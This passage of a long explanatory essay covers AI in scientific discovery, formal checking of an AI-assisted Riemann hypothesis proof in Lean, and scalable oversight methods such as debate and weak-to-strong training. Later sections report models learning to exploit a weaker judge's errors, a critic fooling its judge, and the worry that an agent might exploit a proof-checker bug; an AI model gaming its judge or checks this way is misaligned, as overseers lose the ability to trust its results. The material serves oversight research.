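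Hypotheses can also go unnoticed in papers that nobody has read together. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson saw that one set of papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while another linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn cold and white. No paper connected fish oil with the syndrome. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

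Google's AI co-scientist looks for such connections on a much larger scale. Several agents generate biomedical hypotheses, debate them, rank them and refine the best. In one early test, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA that live as parasites on viruses spread to many species of bacteria. His laboratory had already found the answer but not yet published it. Within two days, the system's top suggestion matched the laboratory's finding that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. Penadés later said that the parts of the answer had all appeared in print separately. The system had combined them, as Swanson did, which is useful but easier than starting from nothing.

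### The enzyme system that Claude found

The enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is disputed, but it is a better-documented case because the company described the search in detail. Anthropic's scientists told Claude to search public databases for interesting, undescribed systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Laboratories already use such enzymes in many genetic tests. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the scientists suggested looking for unfamiliar genes next to the enzyme's own gene. The database held 1.94 billion groups of similar proteins.

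Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours. They examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems, and chose 20 for detailed study. They used about 210 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 for each enzyme. That is too few to read the DNA around every enzyme closely, so ordinary programs must have done much of the early sorting.

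The important step went beyond the assignment. One agent sent another to check a stretch of DNA just in front of an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent loaded it as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T and saw a short pattern repeating at regular intervals. It noted that the arrangement might resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps, searched the literature for similar systems, and wrote a report for the human scientists.

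Anthropic named the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, and it occurs mainly in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists already knew about the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, but Anthropic believed nobody had described the repeats or the partner gene. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why a conventional search could have missed them. Such a search sorts sequences by features its designers chose in advance. Only a person looking at the data can notice anything else, and the databases that person would have to look through double in size every four years.

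Follow-up work under human direction showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, as they do in CRISPR. In earlier measurements of a virus that attacks staphylococci, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long instead of about 30. The team had not shown that the enzyme is active.

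Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) acknowledges that the system's function is unknown. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", but called the finding preliminary. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* quotes Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, calling the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. A Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system. Other scientists had not reviewed Anthropic's paper when it appeared.

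### The Copenhagen group's account

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The New York Times first published his account, which also appears in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) and in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. He says that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same experimental data from 2022 that Claude had supposedly tracked down by itself.

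Mestre had also used Claude for the previous three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on these drafts. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre is ending his projects with Claude and moving to other models.

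Outsiders cannot settle whether Claude drew on its training data to find the DNA repeats without seeing that data, which Anthropic holds. Yoon and colleagues report that the session records show Claude finding the repeats by examining the DNA directly, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is evidence against simple recall, but the records cannot show whether something in Claude's training made it more likely to look in the right place.

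On either account, people were capable of discovering ART. If Mestre's dates are right, they had found the main parts of the system before Claude did. If Claude then found it independently, it reached the repeats in 21 hours, but this isn't directly comparable with Mestre's four years, which covered much more than a first sighting. The agents' main advantage was that they could search for oddities in a database too large for any team of experts to inspect. AI can evidently propose hypotheses worth testing within an accepted theory. The ART case does not show that it can propose hypotheses people would never have reached, and nobody yet knows whether this one will lead to anything useful.

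### When the laboratory is a computer

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so AI models' performance in this field can help show whether they have weaknesses other than the lack of a laboratory. Wang thinks this research is less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis and that AI models can now automate all of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

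In Wang's terms, the agents managed the plumbing, and they had every chance to experiment, but their results still did not satisfy the people who knew the questions best. Wang could reply that the agents lacked know-how, the remaining item on his list, but know-how is hard to separate from intelligence if it includes judging which experiment answers a question and when a result is good enough. The study covers only two cases and came out in July, before an AI model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Still, it shows that giving AI agents a working laboratory may not be enough to make them good scientists.

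### Replacing a theory

No AI system has yet replaced an accepted theory in the natural sciences, as Einstein did with Newton's. Alexander Lerchner's abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing stay within human concepts, would explain why. As Genewein and colleagues present it, Lerchner argues that computing only manipulates symbols, and that someone who experiences the world must first connect those symbols to physical things. A language model would inherit a concept such as force from people who had made that connection, and could not form it from scratch. On this view, AI has passed so many tests recently because the tests cover what people already know how to define and check.

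The argument combines two claims. The stronger claim is that a system needs experience of the world to form new concepts, which would rule out any machine without consciousness. The weaker claim is that it needs contact with the world, which cameras, instruments and robots could provide. Genewein and colleagues seem to rely on the weaker claim when they suggest that future systems could form new concepts from raw sensor data and test them by acting. Such a system would still face what they call the "embodied bottleneck", because it would have to check each new concept against physical reality.

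AlphaZero developed chess ideas without studying human games, which is some evidence that an AI can make discoveries by interacting directly with what it studies. But its designers gave it the rules and a complete description of the board, whereas a scientist who wants to replace a theory has to decide what a description of the world should include.

An early program called BACON shows how much that decision matters. In the 1970s and 1980s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues used it to rediscover known scientific laws from tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, BACON calculated their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it calculated their product. Given each planet's distance from the Sun and the time it takes to orbit, BACON could find in a few steps that the cube of the distance divided by the square of the time is the same for every planet. Jupiter, for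 example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is and takes 11.86 times as long to orbit. The cube of 5.2 is 140.6 and the square of 11.86 is 140.7.

Johannes Kepler published this law in 1619 after years of work. BACON found it easily because its creators had chosen the two relevant quantities and already knew that planets orbit the Sun. King says that inventing concepts a machine's designers did not specify is a central, unresolved challenge.

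Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, counted how often papers introduced a term that later papers reused. The predicted chance was about 5% for papers that used neither AI nor supercomputers and 16% for papers that used both. This difference does not establish that AI helps scientists form new concepts. A new term may name only a method or a molecule, and people presumably coined most of these terms. Bianchini and colleagues also caution that abler researchers may have adopted these tools earlier.

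### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested a more direct test. Researchers would train a model only on material from before general relativity and see whether it could arrive at the theory. Unlike an open problem, this one has a known answer, which the model could not have looked up.

Keeping later knowledge out is difficult, however. A scanned book from 1890 may include an introduction from 1960, and a library catalogue may give the wrong date for a journal. A single page on curved space would ruin the test. Developers also usually finish training a language model on example conversations, which can introduce modern ideas if present-day people or AI systems write them. The question can also reveal the answer. For example, asking the model to treat gravity as a property of space and time supplies much of Einstein's insight.

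The limited supply of old text is a second problem. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne trained the small Ranke-4B models on texts up to fixed dates, the earliest 1913, to help historians explore the writing of a period, not to test whether AI can make discoveries. They used 80 billion tokens, while developers train leading models on tens of trillions. A model this small would probably fail to find general relativity whether or not the abstraction barrier exists, because it would struggle even with physics that was already in the textbooks. Researchers could fill the gap with artificial text, but if a modern model wrote it, later knowledge might leak in again.

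Success would also need careful interpretation. Bernhard Riemann had laid the foundations of the mathematics of curved space in the 1850s, and Einstein learned it with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. A model that repeated Einstein's discovery would have combined existing mathematics with a new physical idea, so it might pass without inventing every concept it needed.

A model could also produce 10,000 theories of gravity, one of which happened to be Einstein's. If the examiners picked it out because they knew the answer, they would have done an essential part of the work themselves. A fairer test would make the model choose its best theory before anyone compared it with Einstein's. The model could check its theories against the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured decades before 1915 and which Einstein used to check his equations.

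## Checking a proof that nobody can read

Einstein spent about eight years looking for general relativity but needed only about a week to check a nearly final version against Mercury's orbit. Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it, and this difference, called the verification gap, lets people rely on systems far more capable than they are. Because of this gap, mathematicians could confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release, before any of them had understood it.

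### Easy to check, hard to find

Suppose a delivery company wants to know whether a driver can visit 60 stops in a round trip of less than 500 kilometres. No computer can try every route, but anyone who finds a short enough route can prove it by adding up 60 distances.

Computer scientists put questions like this in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, such as the route, that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP includes a class called P, the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most experts believe that some NP questions lie outside P, which would make finding an answer harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

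Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most *n* symbols is also an NP question, provided that the time allowed for checking can grow with *n*. The certificate is the proof itself. With no limit on length, a program can still check a given proof, but no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. According to Unverifiable World's *The Mathematician at the Wall*, no program can determine in general how close a search has come to finding a proof.

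The gap may exist for only one of the two answers. If every round trip is longer than 500 kilometres, the company may have no certificate of that fact short enough to check. The company can therefore trust an AI system more easily when it offers a better route than when it reports that none exists.

### Checking a product with random numbers

A checker can sometimes use random choices instead of a certificate. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices without multiplying them. Suppose a machine is given two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns a matrix *C* that is supposed to be their product. The standard method of calculating the product takes 1,000 multiplications for each of its million entries, or a billion in all.

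Freivalds' method starts with a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones. The checker multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and separately multiplies *C* by *r*. If *C* is correct, then

A(Br) = Cr

and the two final lists agree. Each of these three steps takes a million multiplications, so 20 rounds with fresh random lists take 60 million, or 6% of the standard method's billion.

If *C* is wrong, at least one entry is wrong, say the one in row 5, column 8. If that is the only error in its row, the fifth numbers in the two lists differ when the eighth entry of *r* is 1 and agree when it is 0. Other errors in the row may cancel this one, but whatever the other entries of *r* are, at most one of the two possible values of the eighth entry makes the fifth numbers agree. A wrong product therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one round, and at most a 1/2²⁰ chance, or 1 in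 1,048,576, of passing all 20.

This guarantee holds however *C* was produced, even if a machine constructed a wrong *C* to pass the check, as long as the machine could not predict the random lists. The advantage also grows with the size of the matrices. For million-by-million matrices, 20 rounds take about 17,000 times fewer multiplications than the standard method.

### The dispute over computer proofs

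Mathematicians were slower to accept proofs that depended on a computer. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the four-colour theorem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check them. Nobody could repeat the work by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that running the computer was an experiment, and that the theorem rested partly on it. Appel and Haken had written their programs for this one theorem, so a bug might never have shown up in other work.

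A similar argument arose over the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres can't be stacked more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that also relied on long computer calculations. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees for a leading journal worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct.

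Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in January 2003 he announced a project to write the proof in a form that a proof assistant could check. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014. Georges Gonthier had completed the same task for the four-colour theorem in 2005. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a check still relies on a computer, but the program is small and people use it for thousands of other theorems, so any bugs have many chances to show up.

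Traditional proofs can need computer checking too. In 2020, Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked Lean users to check a theorem by him and Dustin Clausen because he was not entirely sure of the proof, and Lean confirmed the theorem.

### How Lean checks a proof

The work begins with a formal statement of the theorem. Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users maintain together, already contained one for the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, it is:

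for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every n = 0, 1, 2, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2

Re(s) is the real part of *s*, and the condition with *n* excludes the trivial zeros. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there. Every function in Lean must have a value at every point, so Mathlib assigns zeta a value at 1 by convention. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the long chain of definitions behind the symbol ζ.

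Lean treats a statement as a type, in the sense that "whole number" and "text" are types in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type, called a proof term. For "if A and B are true, then B and A are true", the term is a small program that takes a pair (*a*, *b*), where *a* proves A and *b* proves B, and returns (*b*, *a*). The checker only has to confirm that each item has the right type. If the program returned (*a*, *b*) instead, the checker would find a proof of A where it needed a proof of B, and reject the program. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would consist of an enormous number of such steps, none of which would take any insight to check.

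People and AI systems usually write proofs in shorthand, which a large part of Lean called the elaborator expands into full proof terms. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks those terms and should reject them if the elaborator has made a mistake. Anyone who trusts the kernel can therefore accept a proof without trusting the elaborator or whoever wrote the shorthand.

The kernel also needs axioms to start from, and Mathlib uses three. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection. The third treats objects as equal once a proof has grouped them together as equivalent. Nearly all mathematicians accept these axioms.

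A formal proof can't skip any steps, so it is usually longer than a written one. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science. It depends heavily on how the code is written. For each page of Naskręcki's written account of the Riemann proof, the original code has about 15,000 lines and Sernau's compact version has about 66.

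### Where an error could still get in

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained on his blog what readers should ask when someone claims that Lean has checked a theorem. His post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), was a response to OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error. Buzzard warned that even the papers with code needed further tests, which in many cases nobody had done systematically.

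The kernel can accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. An author can also include assumptions that contradict each other, such as that a number is greater than 5 and less than 3. Any statement can be proved from such assumptions, including the Riemann hypothesis. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a person has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended one, and that no warning appears if they get it wrong.

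An author could also declare the Riemann hypothesis to be an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, or leave a gap with the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A simple command exposes both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, accepted that an extra axiom might sometimes be reasonable but thought each one made a proof twice as hard to trust.

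The source files pose a different risk, because Lean is a full programming language. *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023) warns that malicious code in these files could interfere with the check. People checking a proof can avoid this by exporting the proof terms to a data file, which contains no code to run, and examining that file with a separate program.

The kernel itself may have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly during 2026, because AI had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

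One precaution is to check the proof with several independently written kernels, since they are unlikely to share a bug. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, compares 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. In its late 2026 round, the official kernel and two of the best-known alternatives, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97. A checker written in Python wrongly accepted four. But the tests cover only the errors that someone thought to test for, so even a perfect score can't rule out an unknown bug. Independent programs also wouldn't help if the flaw were in the logic they all implement.

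Breitner addressed both problems with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

### The check of the Riemann proof

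On 21 November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the formal statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were both correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the joint statement. It answered yes to each of Buzzard's four questions: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

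Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge's wording. To check that he had proved exactly this statement, volunteers wrote a separate file that stated it without proof and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that the statement matched his theorem. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export file.

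Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a detailed log of his own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that 8,322 Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official copies. This rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function. The proof used only the three standard axioms. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement, he had these results:

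| Checker | Written in | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | all 175,187 files, one by one | accepted |
| lean4lean | Lean | all 175,187 files, one by one | accepted, five of them after a rerun with a higher limit on steps |
| nanoda | Rust | the full export | accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | the full export | accepted in just over 3 minutes |
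| Lean's official kernel | C++ | the full export | still running |

The last of these runs was slow because the official kernel can't divide the work among processors. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reported that the run was still unfinished on 22 November. The joint statement nevertheless lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, presumably because someone else's run had finished.

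Sutherland published the files from his checks, so anyone with a large enough computer could repeat them without Claude. This matters because he ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, which may look like letting the company mark its own work. On the more general worry about one computer checking another, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a language model and a kernel are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, because the model works from statistical patterns while the kernel applies fixed rules literally. Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of anything being amiss was "approximately zero".

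The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover four other theorems, including the generalised hypothesis, which concerns a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the proof does not settle similar conjectures about wider families of functions. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved.

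The check was quick partly because the hypothesis was famous and people had already formalised it. A theorem in a new field might need hundreds of new definitions, and people would have to read them all. If AI wrote those too, a wrong definition could go unnoticed in the library and affect everything built on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalise mathematics but fear that a rushed one would do lasting damage.

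### Questioning a stronger mind

A proof in Lean is a fixed document, but a checker who can ask questions can test some claims that have no short proof. Suppose Anna tells Ben, who is colour-blind, that one of his two balls is red and the other green, though they look identical to him. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. If the colours differ, she can always say whether he swapped them. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

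Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. The method can also check a sum that is far too long for the questioner to add up. Take the formula

g(x, y) = x + y + 2xy

and suppose a powerful machine, the prover, claims that its values add up to 6 when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The questioner asks for a formula in *x* alone that already adds up the two cases for *y*. The honest answer is 4*x* + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 5, which add up to 6 as they should.

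She picks a random number, say 7, for *x*. The formula 4*x* + 1 gives 29, so the two values of g(7, *y*) should add up to 29. The prover sends 15*y* + 7, whose values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 22, which do add up to 29. Finally, she picks 4 for *y*. The prover's formula gives 67, and she gets the same answer when she calculates g(7, 4) herself.

A prover that claimed a total of 8 would have to send a false first formula, such as 4*x* + 2. The graphs of the false and true formulas are different straight lines, so they cross at most once. Unless the questioner's random number is the value of *x* where they cross, the prover has to defend another false value in the next round, and the questioner catches it at the end with her own calculation. With 50 variables instead of two, the sum has more than a quadrillion terms, but she needs only 50 rounds. If she chooses each number from a trillion possibilities,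 a false total goes undetected with a probability of at most 1 in 20 billion.

In 1990, building on work by others, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time questioner can settle by interrogating a prover in this way, with only a tiny chance of error. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because the two classes are the same, the questioner can settle every question in NP, as well as the claim that no round trip is shorter than 500 kilometres. The questioner can also settle who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, even if the winning strategy is too long to write down.

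People could use this result to check an ASI's answers only to questions with an exact mathematical form. In the example, the questioner caught a false claim by calculating one value of *g* for herself. The claim that a drug prevents strokes has no such formula, and its truth depends on what happens to patients. Cryptographers have developed related methods that can prove a computer ran a particular program correctly. These methods could confirm that a laboratory's computer ran its statistical analysis correctly, but not that the patients took the drug.

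The theorem also assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power. An AI system might play Hex extremely well and still be unable to calculate the huge sums the questioner would ask about. Debate between AI systems applies the idea of questioning to claims in ordinary language, but without the same mathematical guarantee.

### What a checked proof leaves out

A kernel reports only whether it accepts a proof, but mathematicians usually want more than that. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as a source of understanding as well as the highest degree of certainty.

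Mathematicians who don't understand a proof have a harder time knowing what to try next. For example, number theorists would like to prove a similar hypothesis for functions associated with elliptic curves. Someone who understood the Riemann proof might see which step depends on a special property of Dirichlet L-functions, and whether a different step could replace it. That step is somewhere among the 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other entries in the exported file, but the check doesn't show where. Researchers can change an assumption and see which parts of the proof fail, but this wouldn't show them how to repair it.

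Still, people can use a true result without knowing why it is true. Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. For example, in 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be correct only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. Programmers can now rely on the test without knowing what a theta lift is. The practical gain is small, because other tests were already certain to be correct without the hypothesis.

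Other results had no such substitute. In 1920, Harald Cramér showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the gap between a prime *p* and the next one is at most a fixed multiple of √*p* × ln *p*. Nobody had proved so strong a limit without assuming the hypothesis. Number theorists can now use Cramér's limit in other proofs while they work out why the hypothesis is true.

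## Checking claims that no proof can settle

A proof assistant can't show whether a new alloy will crack in the cold or whether a tax reform will create jobs, because the answers depend on how the world behaves. People can check such claims by trying out the alloy or the reform, even if nobody understands why it should work. When a trial would be too slow or dangerous, they have to judge the argument for the claim instead. An ASI's argument might be too hard for people to judge alone, so researchers have looked for ways to have other AI systems help.

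### Testing by outcome

Metformin, a diabetes drug that scientists still can't fully explain, has passed a test of this kind. In the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, which reported its results in 1998, researchers randomly assigned overweight patients to metformin or to advice on diet, and followed them for a median of 10.7 years. The patients on metformin had about a third fewer serious complications, such as heart attacks and amputations. Because the assignment was random, the only other likely explanation for the difference was luck. The same would be true in a trial of a drug designed by an AI system.

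The study showed that metformin helped patients like those enrolled, at the doses they took, for about a decade. It could not show whether children would benefit, or what the drug does after 40 years. Many outcomes take even longer to appear, and engineers can't wait 10,000 years to find out whether a nuclear waste store stays sealed. They might trust an AI system that had made thousands of correct short-term predictions, but that record is weaker evidence about the distant future, which may depend on things that never mattered in the short term.

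Trials also miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 people given it in a trial will die from it. Doctors prescribed phenformin, a close chemical relative of metformin, for about 20 years before regulators in many countries withdrew it in the 1970s because it sometimes caused a fatal build-up of lactic acid. People can learn from the first deaths a drug causes, but the first failure with an engineered virus could be a pandemic.

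A product can also pass a test without doing what the test is for. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI system could do something similar without any plan to deceive, because training it to score well on a test reinforces whatever raises the score.

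Some claims can't be settled by waiting to see what happens. Suppose an AI system calculates that a treaty would cut the risk of nuclear war this century from 10% to 5%. Nuclear war is unlikely with or without the treaty, and nobody can rerun the century to compare.

### Debate between two AI systems

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge evaluate the work of a stronger system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed one of the best known in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

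In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If both debaters are good enough, each will raise the strongest objection available, so the judge has to follow only one line of argument to its end instead of comparing every destination.

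The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test, but they support it with an argument from complexity theory. They replace the human judge with a fast program, H, that looks at a question *q* and the statements in the debate and accepts or rejects Alice's answer. With one statement from each side, Alice can be sure of winning if

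there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts

where *x* is her statement and *y* is Bob's reply. If Alice only had to produce an *x* that H accepts, debate could settle the questions in NP, with *x* as the certificate. Each further round allows harder questions. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle everything in PSPACE, the same class that a questioner can settle with an interactive proof.

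For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, two more than the true number. The judge asks her to divide the total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and she answers 41,538 and 36,962. If her total is false, at least one of these must be false too. Bob, who has counted the primes himself, points to the second. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. If Alice were honest, Bob would have no false count to point to.

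Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. They describe the PSPACE results only as analogies, since people are not programs and no real system argues perfectly.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob wins the argument about primes because he can count them. In other debates, he may know that Alice's conclusion is false but not where her argument goes wrong. Suppose she defends it with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is false and very hard to find. The judge sees a long argument that Bob can't refute. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every such argument, because a true conclusion might also need 1,000 steps.

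Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it arose naturally in experiments Beth Barnes described in 2020. The problem also weakens the theoretical argument, which assumes that an honest debater can do an enormous amount of computation.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed an earlier fix, in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even if a dishonest one uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of it works.

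Prover-estimator debate keeps the short format and makes Bob's job easier. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, Bob can give her claims low probabilities. She then can't reliably show that any one estimate is unreasonable, so the hidden flaw no longer helps her.

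This protocol sometimes rejects true conclusions. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but if each has a probability of 98%, that falls to 13%. Few people could tell 98% from 99.9% in a matter of judgement, so Bob could defeat a sound argument by giving slightly low estimates. An honest Alice is guaranteed to be able to win only if she can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in these probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct their main theorem because an earlier version defined stability wrongly. An honest Bob can defeat false arguments even without this condition, so the protocol errs by rejecting true conclusions rather than by accepting false ones. But an ASI's most original work might depend on long, unstable arguments of the kind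 the protocol rejects.

### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Another approach is to train a strong system on a weak supervisor's judgements and hope that it learns what the supervisor meant. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 with pairs of language models. They trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, and compared it with the same large model trained on correct ones. The share of the gap that weak supervision recovers is

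(A − W) / (C − W)

where *W* is the small model's accuracy, *A* is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and *C* is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, weak supervision has recovered half the gap.

The large models usually did better than their supervisors. When the training method gave weight to the large model's own confident answers, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Weak supervision recovered much less of the large model's ability in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

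A student can outdo its teacher in this way because a large model has already learned a lot from its earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Random mistakes in the labels form no pattern for it to learn, but consistent mistakes do, and human mistakes are often consistent. For example, if people regularly overrate confident answers, a model can learn to sound confident.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed a problem of this kind and used debate to reduce it. They trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition mathematics, and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions without an answer key. As training went on, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers began to fall, because the stronger model was learning to exploit the judge's errors. In a second version, the stronger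 model also played a critic and received more reward in that role when the judge rejected a solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer.

The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with the critic, and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues trained it on the correct answers instead. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. That share isn't comparable with OpenAI's results, because it is measured from a model the judge had already trained rather than from the judge itself. The gain of two points is small, but the stability matters more, since developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

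The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers limited its objections to 150 words. They think debate training will produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers prevent it. The result was worse in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, where accuracy rose but the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

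### How well judges have done

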